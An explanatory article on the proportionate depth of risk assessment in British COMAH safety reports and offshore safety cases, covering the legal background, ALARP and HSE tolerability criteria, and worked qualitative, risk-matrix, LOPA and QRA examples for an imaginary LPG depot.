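# Proportionate depth of risk assessment in COMAH and offshore safety cases

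## How British law regulates major hazards and where risk assessment fits

A major accident hazard is a source of possible fire, explosion, toxic release or similar event that could kill or seriously injure people or badly damage the environment. Examples include a petrol depot, a chlorine store at a chemical works and a gas platform in the North Sea. In Great Britain, the *Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) govern onshore sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, and the *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* govern installations at sea. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, enforces both with partner bodies.

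Under either set of regulations, the company that runs the plant must assess its own major accident risks and satisfy the regulator that it controls them. Its assessment can range from a written comparison of the plant with published standards to a calculation of how often each accident would happen and how many people it would kill. The regulations leave much of that choice open, which raises the question of how much analysis is enough and who decides.

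### Seveso and Piper Alpha

COMAH began as European law. In 1976 a chemical plant near the Italian town of Seveso released a cloud containing dioxin over the surrounding area, and the European Community responded in 1982 with a directive on industrial major accidents. Revised directives followed in 1996 and 2012. Britain implemented the 1996 directive through the first COMAH regulations, in 1999, and the 2012 directive, Seveso III, through the present regulations, in force since 1 June 2015. According to HSE's *Background for operators*, the present regulations implement all of Seveso III except the requirements on land-use planning near hazardous sites, which Britain handles through planning legislation.

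The offshore safety regime came out of the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a large North Sea oil production platform. Of the 226 men on board 165 died, as did two men on a rescue vessel, according to FABIG's *Piper Alpha Platform, North Sea, UK, 06 July 1988*, an entry in an engineering group's record of fires and explosions. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in 1990, and responsibility for offshore safety passed from the Department of Energy to HSE the next year. The first safety case regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. They required every installation to have a safety case, a document in which the company running the installation shows that it has the major accident hazards under control. After a transitional period that ended on 30 November 1995, nobody could lawfully operate an installation on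 the UK continental shelf without an accepted case, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). The current regulations also cover offshore carbon storage and hydrogen production.

### Goal-setting law

Both regimes are goal-setting: they specify the result an operator must achieve and leave the operator to work out how. A prescriptive rule instead specifies the precaution, as in the regulations the Department of Energy brought in in 1989, which required emergency shutdown valves on offshore pipelines. COMAH's central duty, in regulation 5, sets a goal. Every operator must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and to limit the harm from any that happen. It must also demonstrate to the competent authority that it has done so, and it is in breach if it cannot, even if its plant is safe. The competent authority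 is HSE acting jointly with the environment agency of the nation concerned, except at nuclear sites, where the Office for Nuclear Regulation takes HSE's place.

Researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed offshore managers at 21 companies for HSE's evaluation and found wide support for goal-setting. The managers' most common worry was a return to prescription. However, a duty to take all necessary measures, and prove it, has no obvious stopping point, unlike a requirement to fit a valve.

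### Tiers and the safety report

COMAH classifies sites by the quantity of dangerous substances present. Schedule 1 to *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* sets two thresholds for most of these substances. A site that reaches the smaller threshold but not the larger is a lower-tier establishment, and one that reaches the larger is upper-tier.

| Substance | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
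|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Liquefied flammable gases, including LPG | 50 | 200 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 50 | 200 |
| Petroleum products | 2,500 | 25,000 |

COMAH can apply to a site even when no single substance reaches its threshold. The operator divides the quantity of each substance by its threshold and adds the fractions, separately for health, physical and environmental hazards. COMAH applies if any of these totals is 1 or more. For example, 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia, both toxic, give 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1 against the lower-tier thresholds, so the site is covered. Against the upper-tier thresholds the total is 6/25 + 25/200 = 0.365, so the site stays in the lower tier.

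Setting the tier by the quantity of dangerous substances is quick and hard to dispute, but crude. Thirty tonnes of chlorine put a site in the upper tier whether it is on an empty moor or beside a housing estate. The tier determines which documents an operator must provide to the authority, but not how deep the analysis in them must go.

Operators in both tiers must notify the authority of the dangerous substances they hold. They must also keep a written major accident prevention policy, usually short and simple, and carry it out through a safety management system. Upper-tier operators must also draw up and test an internal emergency plan, give safety information to people an accident could affect, and write a safety report. In the report, the operator must demonstrate that it has identified the major accident hazards and possible scenarios, taken the necessary measures, and built adequate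 safety and reliability into the plant's design, construction, operation and maintenance. The operator must review the report at least every five years, and sooner after a major accident or when new knowledge justifies it.

Schedule 3 to *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* lists the minimum contents of a safety report. Much of the list is descriptive, covering the site and its surroundings, the processes, an inventory of substances, the management system and the equipment for limiting an accident. Paragraph 5 covers risk assessment. The operator must describe the possible major accident scenarios in detail, with "their probability or the conditions under which they might occur", assess the extent and severity of the consequences, with maps or an equivalent showing the areas likely to be affected, and review past accidents with the same substances and processes.

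Because of the "or" in that phrase, an operator may either give a probability or describe the circumstances in which the accident would happen, without putting a number on likelihood. But the operator must always work out how far the harm would reach and how bad it would be.

### Conclusions onshore, acceptance offshore

An offshore safety case contains similar demonstrations. Under regulation 16 of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the company must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks, and assessed their likelihood and consequences, and that it has taken or will take suitable measures to control them.

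Offshore, the operator of a production installation must normally submit its safety case at least six months before the installation starts operating, and may not operate it until the competent authority has accepted the case. For oil and gas, that authority is HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly. The authority must also accept any material change to the case before the change takes effect. If the authority directs the operator to revise its case and does not accept the revision, it can suspend the case, and the installation must then stop operating.

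A new offshore platform cannot start operating without an accepted safety case, but onshore safety reports do not need acceptance. The authority examines the report and sends the operator its conclusions. The operator of a new upper-tier site must wait for those conclusions before it starts building, and again before it starts operating, but they are not a licence. To stop a site, the authority has to serve a prohibition notice, which it must do where the operator's measures are "seriously deficient". An existing chemical works with a mediocre report can therefore keep running while the operator and the inspectors argue about it.

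### Hazard, risk and how to measure them

COMAH defines a hazard as an intrinsic property of a substance or situation with the potential to do damage, and a risk as the likelihood of a specific effect within a specified period or in specified circumstances. For example, a tank of chlorine is a hazard wherever it stands, and one risk it poses is the chance that a leak kills someone in the next street this year.

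Analysts measure the risk of death in several ways. To compare these measures, suppose a site can have only two kinds of accident. A fire, expected once in 1,000 years, would kill two workers. A toxic release, expected once in 100,000 years, would kill 50 people in nearby houses.

Individual risk is the yearly probability that a particular person is killed. If someone living in those houses has a one in five chance of dying when the release happens, that resident's individual risk is 1/100,000 × 1/5, or 1 in 500,000 a year. The "particular person" is usually hypothetical, such as whoever is most exposed or someone living at a fixed point. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the regulator's main statement of how it makes decisions, explains that assessing every real person separately would take a great deal of work and yield little useful information.

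Societal risk is the relation between the frequency of accidents and the number of people they kill. Analysts usually draw it as an F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. At the made-up site, F is about 1 in 990 a year for two or more deaths, because both accidents count, and falls to 1 in 100,000 a year for 50 or more.

Potential loss of life (PLL) reduces the curve to one figure, the expected number of deaths per year. The analyst multiplies each accident's frequency by its deaths and adds the results, which gives 2 × 0.001 + 50 × 0.00001 = 0.0025, or one death every 400 years on average. Four-fifths of that comes from the fire. Anyone who looked only at PLL would see the fire as the main problem and might give little thought to the release that could kill 50 neighbours at once.

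### Good practice and ALARP

The law requires operators to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), not to remove it entirely. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn note for inspectors, treats COMAH's "all measures necessary" as the same test. HSE's current advice to operators also bases the prevention of harm to people on ALARP. In Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), the Court of Appeal held, in effect, that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert. For example, an operator must fit a £5,000 alarm if it would appreciably cut the chance of overfilling a petrol tank, but need not spend £50 million rebuilding the depot to get the same reduction.

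Most operators begin with relevant good practice rather than a calculation like that. Relevant good practice means the standards, codes and guidance that the regulator recognises as the minimum for controlling a given hazard. For a petrol depot, this includes the standards that a joint group of regulators and industry drew up after the 2005 Buncefield explosion. Official guidance quoted in the COMAH Competent Authority's *All Measures Necessary* (2016) describes good practice as a consensus among regulators, technical experts, operators and others on what action is proportionate, one that already takes account of cost and feasibility.

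HSE expects a plant to follow good practice whatever its estimated risk, because other people have already done that weighing. For example, HSE says that if good practice calls for a machine guard, it must be fitted however briefly the machine runs. HSE has found that good practice controls the risk effectively in most cases, so a lot of sound safety work involves no probability calculations.

Good practice is distinct from best practice, so when one company adopts a higher standard, the others do not automatically have to follow, although inspectors may fairly ask whether that standard has become the norm. A new process may have no established practice. The operator then looks at practice in comparable processes and, if that fails, argues from first principles. The COMAH Competent Authority will want to see that argument thoroughly justified.

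### The tolerability bands

HSE also has numbers for how much risk is too much. It first published the scheme for nuclear power stations in 1988 and extended it to all work activities in *Reducing risks, protecting people*, which HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* still lists. The scheme divides risk into three bands, with these boundaries for a person's yearly risk of death:

| Boundary | Workers | Public |
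|---|---|---|
| Between unacceptable and tolerable | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Between tolerable and broadly acceptable | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

HSE would rule out an activity in the top band whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. In the bottom band, HSE regards the risk as insignificant and adequately controlled. It does not usually press for further reduction, though the operator must still take any reasonably practicable measure. In the middle band, the risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP. "Tolerable", as distinct from "acceptable", means that society is willing to live with the risk for some benefit, confident that the people responsible are controlling it properly. The resident near the made-up site, whose risk is 1 in 500,000, falls just inside the middle band.

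The upper limits seldom decide a case, and HSE writes that they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, a category that included offshore oil and gas. Both rates are less than a tenth of the limit for workers. Averages like these can hide a few workers at much higher risk, but most of the argument is about the middle band.

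HSE proposes a single criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk from a major industrial activity as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. The made-up toxic release has a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, which is one-twentieth of that limit. The criterion rests on one political judgement about Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers considered the risk from a group of industrial installations just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that it may not hold for very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

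HSE's withdrawn guidance extended that point into a line on an F-N diagram by assuming a slope of −1, so that accidents with ten times the deaths must be ten times as rare. Accidents causing 500 or more deaths, for example, must occur no more than once in 50,000 years. The criterion was much weaker than the word "intolerable" suggests, because the same guidance told inspectors that HSE's policy was not to enforce risk reduction on grounds of societal risk alone.

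HSE calls all these figures guidelines, to be used with common sense. They are also hard to use for deciding how much analysis a site needs, because inspectors expect deeper analysis the closer a risk is to the top of the middle band, and nobody knows where a risk lies until someone has analysed it. The operator makes the first estimate, in words or numbers, using a method it chooses. Inspectors then have to judge whether that method was good enough for the hazard.

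## Qualitative, semi-quantitative and fully quantified assessment of one site

HSE classes risk assessments by depth as qualitative, semi-quantitative or quantitative. The definitions come from the *Safety Report Assessment Guide* for sites storing liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), which HSE wrote for its inspectors under the earlier COMAH regulations. The *Safety Report Assessment Guide* for highly flammable liquids uses the same wording, and the COMAH Competent Authority was still using the three labels in 2016.

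In a qualitative assessment, the operator identifies and describes the hazards comprehensively and compares a representative selection of them with standards and relevant good practice. In a semi-quantitative assessment, the operator describes how often accidents might happen and how much harm they would do, partly in words and partly in numbers. The operator usually sorts accidents into broad bands of likelihood and consequence to see which matter most. In a quantitative risk assessment (QRA), the operator calculates the frequency and extent of a specified harm to specified people or to the environment, then compares the results with risk criteria.

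The differences are easier to see on a single site. The depot below is imaginary, and its figures are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

### The depot and its fireball

The depot stores 240 tonnes of LPG in four steel vessels, each holding 60 tonnes. This is over the upper-tier threshold of 200 tonnes in *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, so the operator must write a safety report. Road tankers deliver the LPG through a hose. About 150 people live in houses 300 metres from the vessels.

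LPG is a gas at ordinary temperature and pressure, so the vessels store it under pressure to keep it liquid. Suppose a nearby leak catches fire and the flame heats the side of a vessel. Below the liquid level, the boiling LPG carries heat away and the steel stays fairly cool. Above it, the vapour carries away much less heat, so the steel gets hot and weakens. The pressure inside also rises. A relief valve lets some vapour out, but this does not cool the steel, and eventually the wall tears open. The pressure then drops suddenly, leaving the liquid far above its boiling point, and much of it flashes into vapour at once. Engineers call this a boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion, or BLEVE. The fire ignites the LPG vapour, producing a fireball.

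A BLEVE can happen within minutes. MAHB, the European Commission's Major Accident Hazards Bureau, describes a fire at an LPG road tanker where two shut-off valves failed to close and the tanker exploded about seven minutes later. A 60-tonne vessel may take longer to fail, but HSE wants safety reports to assume that the fire service will not cool nearby plant for the first 20 minutes.

Whatever the depth of assessment, the operator has to work out how far the fireball would reach and whom it would kill. HSE asks for the number of deaths and serious injuries expected in the worst case. The operator must assume that the vessel is full and that all its contents escape, and may not assume a smaller release by relying on a shut-off system that could fail.

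HSE's LPG guide gives typical formulas for a fireball containing *m* tonnes of LPG:

radius in metres = 29 × ∛*m*

duration in seconds = 4.5 × ∛*m*

The cube root of 60 is about 3.9, so one of the depot's vessels would produce a fireball with a radius of 114 metres, lasting about 18 seconds. Its surface gives off around 270 kilowatts per square metre. HSE considers it reasonable to assume that the fireball just touches the ground, which puts its centre 114 metres up. Someone standing outside the houses is then √(300² + 114²) = 321 metres from the centre. The heat received falls with the square of distance, so they receive about 270 × (114/321)² = 34 kilowatts per square metre, more than 30 times the strength of bright sunshine.

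Injury depends on both the strength of the heat and the time it lasts. Analysts combine the two in a thermal dose, which is the heat in kilowatts per square metre raised to the power 4/3 and multiplied by the seconds of exposure. At the houses the dose is about 1,900 thermal dose units. The same calculation gives the distance at which a person outdoors would receive each of the doses that HSE uses to classify harm:

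| Thermal dose (units) | HSE's description | Distance from the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Death | 250 m |
| 1,800 | Significant likelihood of death | 310 m |
| 1,000 | Dangerous for average members of society | 390 m |
| 500 | Dangerous for vulnerable people | 520 m |

A "dangerous" dose has about a 1% chance of killing a healthy person. The distances are somewhat too long, because they ignore the heat that moisture in the air absorbs. They are also imprecise, since HSE puts the typical uncertainty in a fireball's hazard range at plus or minus 50%.

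Most residents would be indoors. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority says in its *Cover Note Amendments to Guidance on TLUP March 2026* (2026) that fireballs are so brief that people inside buildings are generally safe, unless the heat is strong enough to set the building alight quickly. Suppose a resident spends a fifth of the time outdoors and the rest indoors, and the chance of dying in a fireball is 0.6 outdoors and 0.1 indoors. The overall chance of death is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. With 150 residents, the expected number of deaths is 30.

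Ellis (2003), in *The Ongoing Challenge of Demonstrating ALARP in COMAH Safety Reports*, drew on work for several companies at the consultancy ABB Eutech. He found that operators were generally reluctant to put an estimated death toll in a public document, because cautious assumptions tend to inflate the figure and operators worried about how local residents would read it.

So even a "qualitative" safety report contains a good deal of consequence calculation. The three depths of assessment differ mainly in how the operator deals with likelihood.

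### Describing the risk in words

For a qualitative assessment, the depot's operator first lists what could go wrong. HSE's guide offers a checklist of causes, including aircraft impact, flooding, a vehicle hitting a vessel, an overfilled tank, sabotage, unnoticed corrosion and power failure. A checklist may be enough for a simple site, but a complicated or novel one would normally need a more thorough method, such as a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, people who know the plant go through it section by section and ask what would happen if the flow, pressure or temperature departed from the design.

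The list has to include more than the fireball. HSE expects an LPG site to consider at least holes in a vessel above and below the liquid level, broken pipes, overfilling, and explosions of both road tankers and storage vessels. The operator can still group similar accidents. If six failures would all release LPG at about the same rate, the operator needs to describe the consequences of only one, as long as it has identified all six.

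For each accident the operator then sets out the causes, consequences and controls. For the fireball, the operator might describe a tanker hose splitting during unloading, the gas igniting and the flame reaching a vessel. The controls would include a valve that staff can close from a safe distance, water sprays to cool the vessels, and enough space between the vessels and the unloading bay. The operator checks each control against the LPG industry's codes, HSE guidance and any specific legislation.

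Suppose the only gap the comparison finds is that nothing stops a reversing tanker from hitting the end vessel. The operator installs barriers. It could see that they were missing without calculating a probability, and a calculation might well have left out the collision.

The operator still has to address likelihood. At the lowest level of proportionality, if it can show that it designed, built and runs the plant to current standards, a term such as "unlikely" for each accident will usually do. HSE's guide reproduces a scale of these terms from the chemical industry's guidance on chlorine emergencies. On that scale, "unlikely" means between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year, and "quite unlikely" means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. A "quite unlikely" accident is therefore ten times as frequent as an "unlikely" one, which few readers of a safety report would guess without seeing the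 scale.

The regulations also allow the operator to describe the conditions in which the accident would happen instead of estimating its likelihood. The operator must then show that its safeguards make those conditions very unlikely to arise. HSE thinks this is possible only for certain intrinsically safe systems, such as a vessel that is unlikely to build up pressure because it has two independent vents open to the air. In HSE's view, large LPG tanks can never be completely intrinsically safe, because so many different events can empty them.

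A qualitative assessment is cheap. The depot's own staff could do most of it, and they need to know how the plant works and what the codes require. But it gives them little help in comparing accidents. HSE gives the example of two accidents, one of "medium likelihood" with a few deaths and the other of "very low likelihood" with many, where the words alone do not show which is worse.

### Putting the fireball on a risk matrix

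A risk matrix, which is a grid of likelihood against severity, makes that comparison possible. The analyst puts each accident in a cell, and each cell has a level of risk. In a calibrated matrix, the likelihood bands have numerical limits, and the designer chooses the risk levels to fit published criteria such as HSE's tolerability limits.

Ellis describes a calibrated matrix with five severity bands and seven likelihood bands. The depot needs only the five rarest likelihood bands, since nobody would tolerate a major accident there more than once a century. The matrix below uses his bands and his split of HSE's middle band into lower and upper parts. The levels in the cells are illustrative.

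| Severity | Extremely unlikely (10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ a year) | Very unlikely (10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵) | Improbable (10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴) | Remote (10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³) | Occasional (10⁻³ to 10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths | Lower middle | Upper middle | **Upper middle** | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Extremely serious: one or a few deaths | Broadly acceptable | Lower middle | Upper middle | Upper middle | Unacceptable |
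| Major: one or a few major injuries | Broadly acceptable | Broadly acceptable | Lower middle | Upper middle | Upper middle |
| Serious: one or a few serious injuries | Broadly acceptable | Broadly acceptable | Broadly acceptable | Lower middle | Upper middle |
| Minor: one or a few minor injuries | Broadly acceptable | Broadly acceptable | Broadly acceptable | Broadly acceptable | Lower middle |

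In the top row, "unacceptable" starts at 10⁻⁴ a year (1 in 10,000), which is HSE's limit for a member of the public. In the lower middle cells, the risk is tolerable if further reduction would cost more than the improvement is worth. In the upper middle cells, it is tolerable only if further reduction is impracticable or its cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

Thirty deaths put the depot's fireball in the top row. The team chooses the column by comparing the accident with the description of each band. An accident is "remote" if it has happened elsewhere in the industry on similar technology, and "improbable" if it is foreseeable but needs more than one layer of protection to fail. LPG vessels have exploded elsewhere, which suggests "remote". At the depot, however, the shut-off valve and the water sprays would both have to fail, so the team moves the fireball down a band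 to "improbable". This puts it in the upper middle cell, shown in bold, and the operator must look for further measures.

Ellis describes a real case that ended in the same cell. A chemical works near housing received liquid sulphur dioxide by road tanker, and the study team considered what would happen if a driver set off with the hose still attached. The team's modelling showed that the gas could kill people several hundred metres away, so it rated the accident catastrophic. It first rated the likelihood remote, based on incidents elsewhere, then lowered it to improbable because the site had gates around the tanker and an emergency shutdown system.

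The team then checked the European industry code for sulphur dioxide and found that the site had none of the five precautions it suggested against a drive-away. It chose barriers with an interlock that keeps them closed while the hose is in use. A later review added a rule that staff take the driver's keys during unloading. The ideas for these precautions came from good practice and from people who knew the site. The matrix gave the team a reason to look beyond the existing gates, which might otherwise have seemed good enough.

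Ellis's teams found frequency far harder to judge than severity, because most processes are complicated and can fail in many ways. Each entry in the matrix also covers only one accident, whereas HSE's criteria apply to all the risk a site imposes on someone. The COMAH Competent Authority, writing about environmental risk, warns that several accidents that are each broadly acceptable can add up to a site in the middle band. Other weaknesses of matrices affect how far they should be trusted, but a team can handle this one simply by adding the frequencies together. That requires more precise figures than bands whose upper limit is ten times the lower.

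### Layers of protection analysis

Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) gives a frequency for one accident at a time. The analyst estimates how often an initiating event occurs, then multiplies by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. The COMAH Competent Authority describes LOPA as a systematic way to find the gap between a proposed design and the threshold frequency for the accident.

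Here is a calculation for the depot, starting from a split tanker hose:

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| A hose splits during unloading | 0.01 a year |
| The remotely operated shut-off valve fails to close | 0.03 |
| The gas ignites and the flame plays on a vessel | 0.1 |
| The water sprays fail to keep the vessel cool | 0.1 |
| **Fireball from this cause** | **0.000003 a year** |

The answer is 3 in a million a year. The figure for the valve is the typical value in HSE's guide. The figure for the sprays assumes that a member of staff has to turn them on. The COMAH Competent Authority considers a probability between 0.1 and 0.01 reasonable for a person failing to react to an alarm or forgetting to close a valve, depending on training and competence. The probability of ignition is multiplied in the same way, although ignition is a circumstance and not a safeguard.

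If the company's target for any single cause is 1 in a million a year, the depot's result is three times too high. The operator could add a second valve that closes automatically when a detector senses gas. HSE's guide gives 0.01 as a typical probability that an automatic shut-off valve fails to close, so the valve would reduce the result to 3 in 100 million a year, far below the target.

That is only true if the two valves fail independently. If the fire could burn through a cable that serves both, or if the same fitter maintains both badly, the second valve is much more likely to fail when the first one has. If it fails on one in ten of those occasions instead of one in a hundred, the result is 3 in 10 million, which is ten times the figure from simple multiplication but still within the target.

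In the tanker fire that MAHB describes, one of the failed valves should have closed automatically within 20 seconds. The investigators found that its nylon plunger was too weak to push the release lever while under pressure. A valve with this fault may fail every time the pressure is high, and a typical failure rate will not show this.

The right figure also depends on the accident. A bund is a wall around a storage tank that catches spills. For a bund around flammable liquids, the COMAH Competent Authority treats 0.1 as a typical failure probability when the tank leaks. The typical figure is 1 when the tank bursts, because a surge of liquid goes over even a well-built wall.

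Many safety reports estimate the likelihood of an accident by multiplying the likelihoods of an initiating event, a control system failure and a human error. HSE may accept this, but it also warns that there could be a dozen ways for the control system to fail and several ways for a person to respond wrongly, and that those probabilities usually add. If each of a dozen faults has a 0.01 chance of disabling the system, its failure probability is about 0.11. An analyst who thought of only one of them would underestimate the likelihood of the accident by a factor of about eleven.

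### The full calculation

A QRA covers all the significant causes and outcomes. The analyst chooses a set of failures, estimates how often each occurs, works out what each could lead to, models the heat, blast or toxic gas, converts that into a chance of death, and counts the people in reach. *A Guide To Quantitative Risk Assessment for Offshore Installations* (Spouge, 1999) has separate chapters on most of these stages. An offshore QRA also has an evacuation stage, because people on a burning platform have to leave by helicopter or lifeboat or escape into the sea.

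The depot assessment uses an assumed fireball frequency of 10 in a million a year for each vessel. HSE's LPG guide gives 3 in a million a year as a typical frequency for the sudden catastrophic failure of a vessel. The assumed figure is about three times higher to allow for vessels that burst because a fire has heated them.

An event tree shows where the total comes from. The analyst begins with a failure, branches at each point where events could go more than one way, and gives every branch a probability. The probabilities at each branching point must add up to 1, and multiplying along a path gives the frequency of its outcome. EPD, Hong Kong's Environmental Protection Department, has published an event tree for an LPG vessel that fails suddenly without a fire. It puts a probability of 0.9 on immediate ignition, which produces a fireball. The other 0.1 leads to a flash fire, in which the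 gas drifts as a cloud before it ignites. With those probabilities, the tree for one of the depot's vessels is:

| How the vessel fails | Failures per million years | Ignition | Outcome | Outcomes per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suddenly, without a fire | 3 | Immediate (0.9) | Fireball | 2.7 |
| Suddenly, without a fire | 3 | Delayed (0.1) | Flash fire | 0.3 |
| In a fire | 7.3 | Certain (1) | Fireball | 7.3 |

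The two routes to a fireball add up to 10 per million years, or 1 in 100,000 a year. The flash fires are rare enough to leave out here, although a real QRA would keep them in the calculation.

Nearly three-quarters of the fireballs come from fires, and how often a vessel is in a fire depends a lot on the site. According to Goose (1995), HSE's first computer model for LPG sites used one fixed BLEVE frequency everywhere. In the 1990s HSE came to see this as a weakness, because BLEVEs caused most of the risk at the distances that mattered, and it developed a second program, ALIBI, to assess how a BLEVE might occur at an installation.

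The rest of the chain uses the consequence figures for the fireball, which are 30 deaths and a 0.2 chance of death for each resident:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of a fireball at the depot | 4 vessels × 1 in 100,000 | 4 in 100,000 a year |
| Individual risk to a resident | 4 in 100,000 × 0.2 | 8 in a million a year |
| Potential loss of life | 4 in 100,000 × 30 deaths | 0.0012 deaths a year |

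A resident's risk of 8 in a million a year is in HSE's middle band, so the operator must show that it is ALARP. The potential loss of life is equivalent to one death every 830 years or so, but the deaths would come from the depot's fireball, which would kill 30 people at once and happen once every 25,000 years on average. On the F-N line from HSE's withdrawn guidance, an accident with 30 deaths becomes intolerable at about 1 in 3,000 a year, and the fireball is roughly eight times less likely.

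So far the QRA has confirmed what the matrix already showed, at greater expense. It becomes more useful when the operator is considering an improvement. Suppose a heat-resistant coating on the vessels would halve the number that burst in a fire. The frequency of fireballs at the depot would fall from 4 to about 2.5 in 100,000 a year, and the potential loss of life from 0.0012 to about 0.0008 deaths a year. The matrix would show no benefit, because the fireball would stay in the same cell. With the QRA, the operator can compare the reduction of about 0.0004 deaths a year with the price of the coating.

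HSE also expects operators to examine how much their conclusions depend on uncertain inputs. At the depot, the resident's risk could be eight times lower or twelve times higher and still be in the middle band. The finding that the operator must show the risk to be ALARP is therefore fairly secure, even though the failure frequency is little better than an informed guess. The estimate of the coating's benefit is much less secure, because it is proportional to the assumed number of vessels that burst in fires.

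The depot's QRA is only a few lines long because it covers one type of accident with one set of consequences. For a complex site, HSE thinks an analyst may need to cover a few hundred accidents. Gas clouds travel with the wind, so many of these accidents need separate calculations for different wind directions and weather, and for day and night. It is also too crude to assume that everyone has the same chance of death. For toxic releases, Ellis's firm calculated the areas within which 1%, 10%, 50% and 90% of people would receive a fatal dose, then modelled the plume travelling towards the most crowded neighbourhood to get the worst case.

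The operator also has to justify its failure rates. It can use a handbook figure for hoses, for example, only if it inspects and maintains its own hoses as well as the companies behind the data did. If an accident requires several failures, the analyst may have to build a fault tree, which works backwards from the accident through every combination of failures that could cause it. HSE calls such methods labour-intensive, and Ellis writes that they need specialists. He found that most operators tried to avoid the cost of using QRA extensively.

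### Between the three depths

In practice the three depths of assessment overlap. The COMAH Competent Authority classes LOPA as semi-quantitative, yet every entry in a LOPA table can be a number, and the Authority describes each line as equivalent to a branch of an event tree. The depot's calculation for the split hose would fit into a QRA unchanged.

QRA also varies widely in depth. HSE tells its inspectors that QRA need not mean a full numerical analysis with risk contours (lines on a map joining places with the same individual risk) and F-N curves, and that the right amount of calculation depends on the site. The depot's short calculation has neither contours nor a curve, but it fits HSE's definition of a QRA because it gives the frequency and extent of a specified harm to specified people and compares the results with criteria.

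Risk contours and an F-N curve would add very little at the depot. A fireball spreads its heat equally in all directions, so the contours would be rings around the vessels. The curve would be a flat line at 4 in 100,000 a year that stops at 30 deaths. At a works with dozens of toxic substances and a town on one side, the contours would bulge downwind and the curve would separate frequent small accidents from rare disasters, which a short table could not do.

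An operator can also assess different accidents in the same safety report at different depths. If a cloud of flammable gas would thin out before it reached anyone outside the site, HSE accepts a sentence or two dismissing the off-site risk of a flash fire. If the cloud could cover a densely populated area, HSE wants a detailed analysis that accounts for the chance of ignition. The depot's operator might therefore calculate the fireball in full, run a LOPA on the tanker hose, and cover a weeping flange in a short paragraph that cites the relevant code.

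## What determines the depth required at a chemical site

HSE wants the depth of analysis to be proportionate to the scale and nature of the site's major accident hazards and to the risk they pose to neighbouring people and the environment, including individual and societal risk. This is why the depot's operator can cover a weeping flange in a paragraph and calculate a fireball in full. The rule comes from HSE's guidance, not the COMAH regulations.

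Two identical plants may need different assessments if they have different neighbours. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, a circular for inspectors, separates the extent of an accident (roughly how far the harm reaches) from its severity (roughly how many people it hurts and how badly). The same accident at both plants would have the same extent but different severity.

### HSE's five factors

HSE tells inspectors to form a view on proportionality before they start assessing the risk analysis in a safety report. The view rests on the severity of the worst possible accident and on the individual and societal risk that existing safeguards leave. HSE lists five factors that matter:

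- the quantity of dangerous substances, the size of the vessels, and properties such as toxicity and flammability
- the location of the site in relation to people outside it
- the density and type of the population nearby, such as homes, hospitals and schools
- the number of people on site
- the way individual risk changes with distance.

Vessel size matters separately from total quantity. Each of the LPG depot's four 60-tonne vessels could produce a fireball with a radius of 114 metres, lasting 18 seconds. If the depot kept the same 240 tonnes in a single vessel, its tier would not change, but HSE's formulas would give a fireball with a radius of 180 metres, lasting 28 seconds.

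The type of population can matter as much as its size. At 450 metres from one of the depot's vessels, the heat from a fireball would be below the dose HSE considers dangerous for average members of society, but above the dose it considers dangerous for vulnerable people. A nursing home at that distance would therefore affect the assessment much more than a warehouse would.

The depth required depends partly on how quickly the risk falls with distance from the site. A fireball's heat drops off within a few hundred metres, so the analyst needs to count only the houses nearby. Toxic gas can drift for kilometres and reach far more people.

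HSE gives no weights for combining the factors and leaves inspectors to judge how much each one matters. But it says that a site near the top of the tolerable band deserves more of inspectors' time than a similar site near the bottom.

### Which risk counts

The depth depends on the risk with the site's present safeguards, before the operator adds any further measures it has identified. At the depot, that is the resident's risk of 8 in a million a year without the heat-resistant coating, even if the operator intends to buy it. Otherwise a company could promise an improvement, assume that it works, and use the lower risk to justify a less detailed assessment. That assessment might then fail to show whether the improvement was enough.

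Existing safeguards reduce the estimated likelihood of an accident but not its worst-case death toll. The depot's shut-off valve makes a hose fire less likely to burst a vessel, but a burst would still kill 30 people. HSE insists that safety reports include rare accidents with severe consequences, and where an accident could kill many people, it wants a clear and robust case that the safeguards are sufficient. Even with good safeguards, therefore, a site where a severe accident is possible is not equivalent to one where it isn't.

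### Estimating the risk before analysing it

This leaves a circular problem. The operator needs to know the risk to decide how carefully to estimate it.

HSE's method starts from the worst-case death toll, which every safety report must contain whatever its depth. Combining this with a rough frequency for the worst accident gives a crude estimate of societal risk. If the estimate is cautious, its errors will lead to too much analysis, which wastes money, more often than to too little.

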